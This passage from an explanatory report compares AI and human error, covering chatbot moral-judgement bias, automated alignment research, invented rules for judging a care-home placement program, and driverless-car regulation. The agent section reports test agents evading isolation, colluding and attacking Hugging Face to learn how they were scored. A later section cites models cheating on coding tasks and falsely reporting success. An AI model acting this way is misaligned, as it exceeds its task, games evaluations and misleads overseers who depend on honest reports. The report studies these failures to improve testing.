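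The cause of these errors may persist in later models. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong biases in the version trained to be a chatbot, but not in the one without that training. Training on what people approve of may therefore have introduced an error that people don't make. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, urge caution about all such measurements, because relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" can change a model's answers. This makes a model's moral views harder to determine, but it is also further evidence that wording affects its advice.

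### Agents that join in

Mistakes can also spread from one AI agent to another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

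More than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board at the height of the attack quickly took part. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. Together they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have managed alone.

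People also commit fraud together, but whoever plans it has to find willing partners and trust them not to go to the police. In the dice game in section 6, about half of the human agents refused to cheat. Agents that run on the same model, or on a few similar ones, may nearly all respond the same way when invited to join a fraud.

We can't estimate a rate for ordinary work from this one incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the message board, and many of those that did had accidentally received impossible tasks. But the incident does show that testing agents one at a time is not enough. A region that planned to run hundreds of copies of a program should test them in groups and check whether one misbehaving copy can recruit the rest.

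### Errors that reviewers miss

Sections 3 and 8 discussed proposals to let AI systems do the research that makes their successors safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this could go badly wrong even if no system tries to deceive anyone. The research has to end in a judgement about whether the next system is safe. That judgement depends on questions with no agreed way of checking the answer, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.

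Human researchers get such questions wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find an AI system's errors harder to spot:

- Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- Some mistakes will be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.
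- Agents that share training data and methods will tend to make related mistakes.
- Agents can produce more research than reviewers have time to check, and connections between mistakes become harder to see.
- Some arguments may use ideas that people can't follow.

Training a system on reviewers' approval can reduce the total number of errors while increasing the number that matter, which are the ones reviewers miss. Suppose people make ten errors in every 100 research reports, and reviewers catch eight. The trained system makes only five, but reviewers catch just one. It is twice as good as people if we count all errors, and eight times as good if we count only the errors reviewers catch, but it leaves four errors undetected, while people leave two.

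Related errors make a body of evidence look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe. If each paper has an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption and would be misleading if it were false. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%.

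This argument is mainly about future research, and nobody has measured whether AI systems leave more undetected errors in research than people do. Bowkis and colleagues cite related evidence that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Both models have since had successors. People also caught these faults, so the figures don't show how often reviewers miss them.

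A tester can measure these errors indirectly with questions whose answers experts know and ordinary reviewers don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest such tests, along with research problems that people solved after a model's training ended. In most fields, later experiments would expose the mistakes. The Institute's researchers are more worried about safety research because a mistaken verdict could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

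### Five rules for one program

A tester who knows about a new kind of error still has to decide how much it should count. An invented case shows where five possible rules differ. In it, a region receives 10,000 care-home applications a year and assigns points to each harm.

| Harm | Points | Officials, per year | Program, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant goes to the wrong home | 1 | 400 | 250 |
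| A family receives someone else's medical records | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| A fault sends 1,000 people to the wrong home at once | 2,000 | Never | 1% chance |

The fault counts for more than 1,000 separate misplacements because the region could not rehouse so many people quickly. The rules lead to different decisions:

| Rule | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest weighted total of harms | Use the program | Ten more records go astray each year, with a 1% yearly risk of 1,000 misplacements |
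| No worse than people in any class of error | Keep the officials until the developer fixes the program | 150 more people a year in the wrong home |
| A ceiling on severe harms | Use the program in batches of 100, with a check after each | 20,000 extra days of waiting a year |
| Autonomy only where a human record exists | Use the program for familiar applications | 15 more people a year in the wrong home than with full use |
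| A wider margin where evidence is thin | Use batches, and wait for three years without a fault | 450 more people in the wrong home during the wait |

The weighted total is 400 + 20 = 420 points for the officials and 250 + 40 + 20 = 310 for the program, so the program wins easily. It would lose only if the region gave the fault more than 13,000 points. If the figure is above that under some admissible models of values and below it under others, the unanimity rule gives no verdict. A total also allows gains for some people to make up for losses to others, and families whose records go missing may not care that the waiting list is better managed.

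The region must also decide whether a harm counts for more when a machine causes it. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models both judge the same driving harms more harshly if the car was driverless. But an applicant placed in the wrong home is equally badly off whether a person or a program made the choice. Extra points for a machine's error need a further reason, such as staff having no practice in recognising or repairing this type of mistake.

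Requiring the program to be no worse than people in any class of error protects those families, but the result depends on how the tester defines the classes. If "system-wide fault" is a class, the human rate is zero, and no program with any chance of such a fault can pass. Defining classes by what happens to people makes more sense. All misplacements then fall into one class, which the program passes with an average of 260 against 400 for people. The program still fails on medical records, but the developer might fix that by having a person send them.

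Testing many small classes separately would also fail good programs by chance. If a program were exactly as good as people in 20 classes, and each independent test had a 5% chance of wrongly finding it worse, the program would fail at least one test 64% of the time.

For the ceiling, suppose the region allows at most a 0.1% chance a year of an event that harms more than 100 people. Testing can't establish this, because the 3/r rule would require about 3,000 years without such an event. The region can instead limit how many people a fault can affect. If the program handles 100 applications at a time and an official checks a sample before the next batch, a fault that the official can recognise will affect at most 100 people. The table assumes that this adds two days to each wait. A ceiling isn't enough on its own, though, because a program that misplaced 4,000 people one at a time would never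 exceed it.

The fourth rule lets the program decide only the types of application that officials have handled often enough for the region to know how well the officials do. If that covers 9,000 of the 10,000 applications and mistakes are evenly spread, the program prevents 135 misplacements in an ordinary year instead of 150. The rule resembles the pessimistic agent in section 4, which avoids events without a precedent. But the program can still fail in a new way on a familiar type of application, so the system-wide fault remains possible. The rule also excludes jobs that no person has done, even useful ones.

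With a margin that widens when evidence is thin, the program passes only if it would still be better when each uncertain rate is as bad as the evidence allows. In a trial where each side handles 1,000 applications, the program might make 25 ordinary misplacements and the officials 40. The 95% interval for that difference runs from just below zero to about 31, so the trial isn't quite enough for the program to pass. With 10,000 applications to each side and the same rates, the interval runs from 101 to 199 and the program passes.

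The system-wide fault is much harder to rule out. Without such a fault, the program is 130 points a year better than the officials, so the chance of a fault must be below 6.5% a year for the program to remain better overall. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 45 years without a fault. Running the same program in 45 regions for one year would not be enough, because the trials would not be independent. If batches of 100 cut the harm from a fault to 200 points, three years would be enough, and the region could spend them running the program beside the officials without acting on its decisions.

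The region can combine these rules. A weighted total suits frequent harms that the region can measure, as long as the program does better than people under every admissible model of values. Severe harms need a ceiling that comes from how the region uses the program, because no feasible trial can establish a very low rate. The margin can start wide and shrink as evidence builds up. If the program then does worse in one class of error, the region should investigate and repair it, but need not always reject it. The human record is a sensible boundary for the first year of use, but it shouldn't be permanent, because the region would never learn whether the program could do more.

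### What driving law requires

Governments have already had to make this choice for driverless cars. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry advised that licensing automated driving is justified only if it promises less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". This test is close to the weighted total. The commission accepted that some risk would remain, but it put protecting people ahead of preventing property damage and rejected offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable accident.

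Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The first aim uses a good holder of the role as the comparator, and the second uses the status quo trajectory. A car safer than the average driver could meet the second aim and fail the first, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

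How well Waymo's cars do depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's figure for serious crashes. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. With an 82% reduction, Waymo would pass the British test on this measure too if careful drivers have a third as many such crashes as average ones, but not if they have a tenth as many.

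Waymo also reports reductions in injury crashes of 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, found a smaller advantage. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

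The same study's results varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the cars' crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was higher than human drivers', according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). A regulator who required the cars to be no worse than human drivers in any city would have kept them out of Austin, or at least asked whether the result there was due to chance.

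Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so their crash figures are weak evidence about other roads. Safety advocates quoted in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) consider the data incomplete, and a car that blocks an ambulance or a junction will rarely appear in it. A regulator comparing the cars with human drivers has to count such cases for both, because people block ambulances too.

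An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the kind of error that an average can hide. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the accident as a collision with the side of the car, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Engineers hired to investigate concluded that an alert human driver would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

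The human driver who first hit the pedestrian fled, an error that driverless cars are unlikely to make. A weighted total would count both types of error, and Cruise's cars might still have passed. A separate class for injuries made worse after a crash would have drawn attention to how the Cruise car dragged her, but only if someone had thought of that class beforehand. A limit on severe harm might have led designers to keep the car still after any impact with a person until someone had checked underneath.

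California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars about three weeks later, saying that the cars were a danger to the public and that the company had given misleading information. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars, since all of them could have made the same mistake. Such a repair can remove an error from a whole fleet at once. It also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because the cars drove them with different software.
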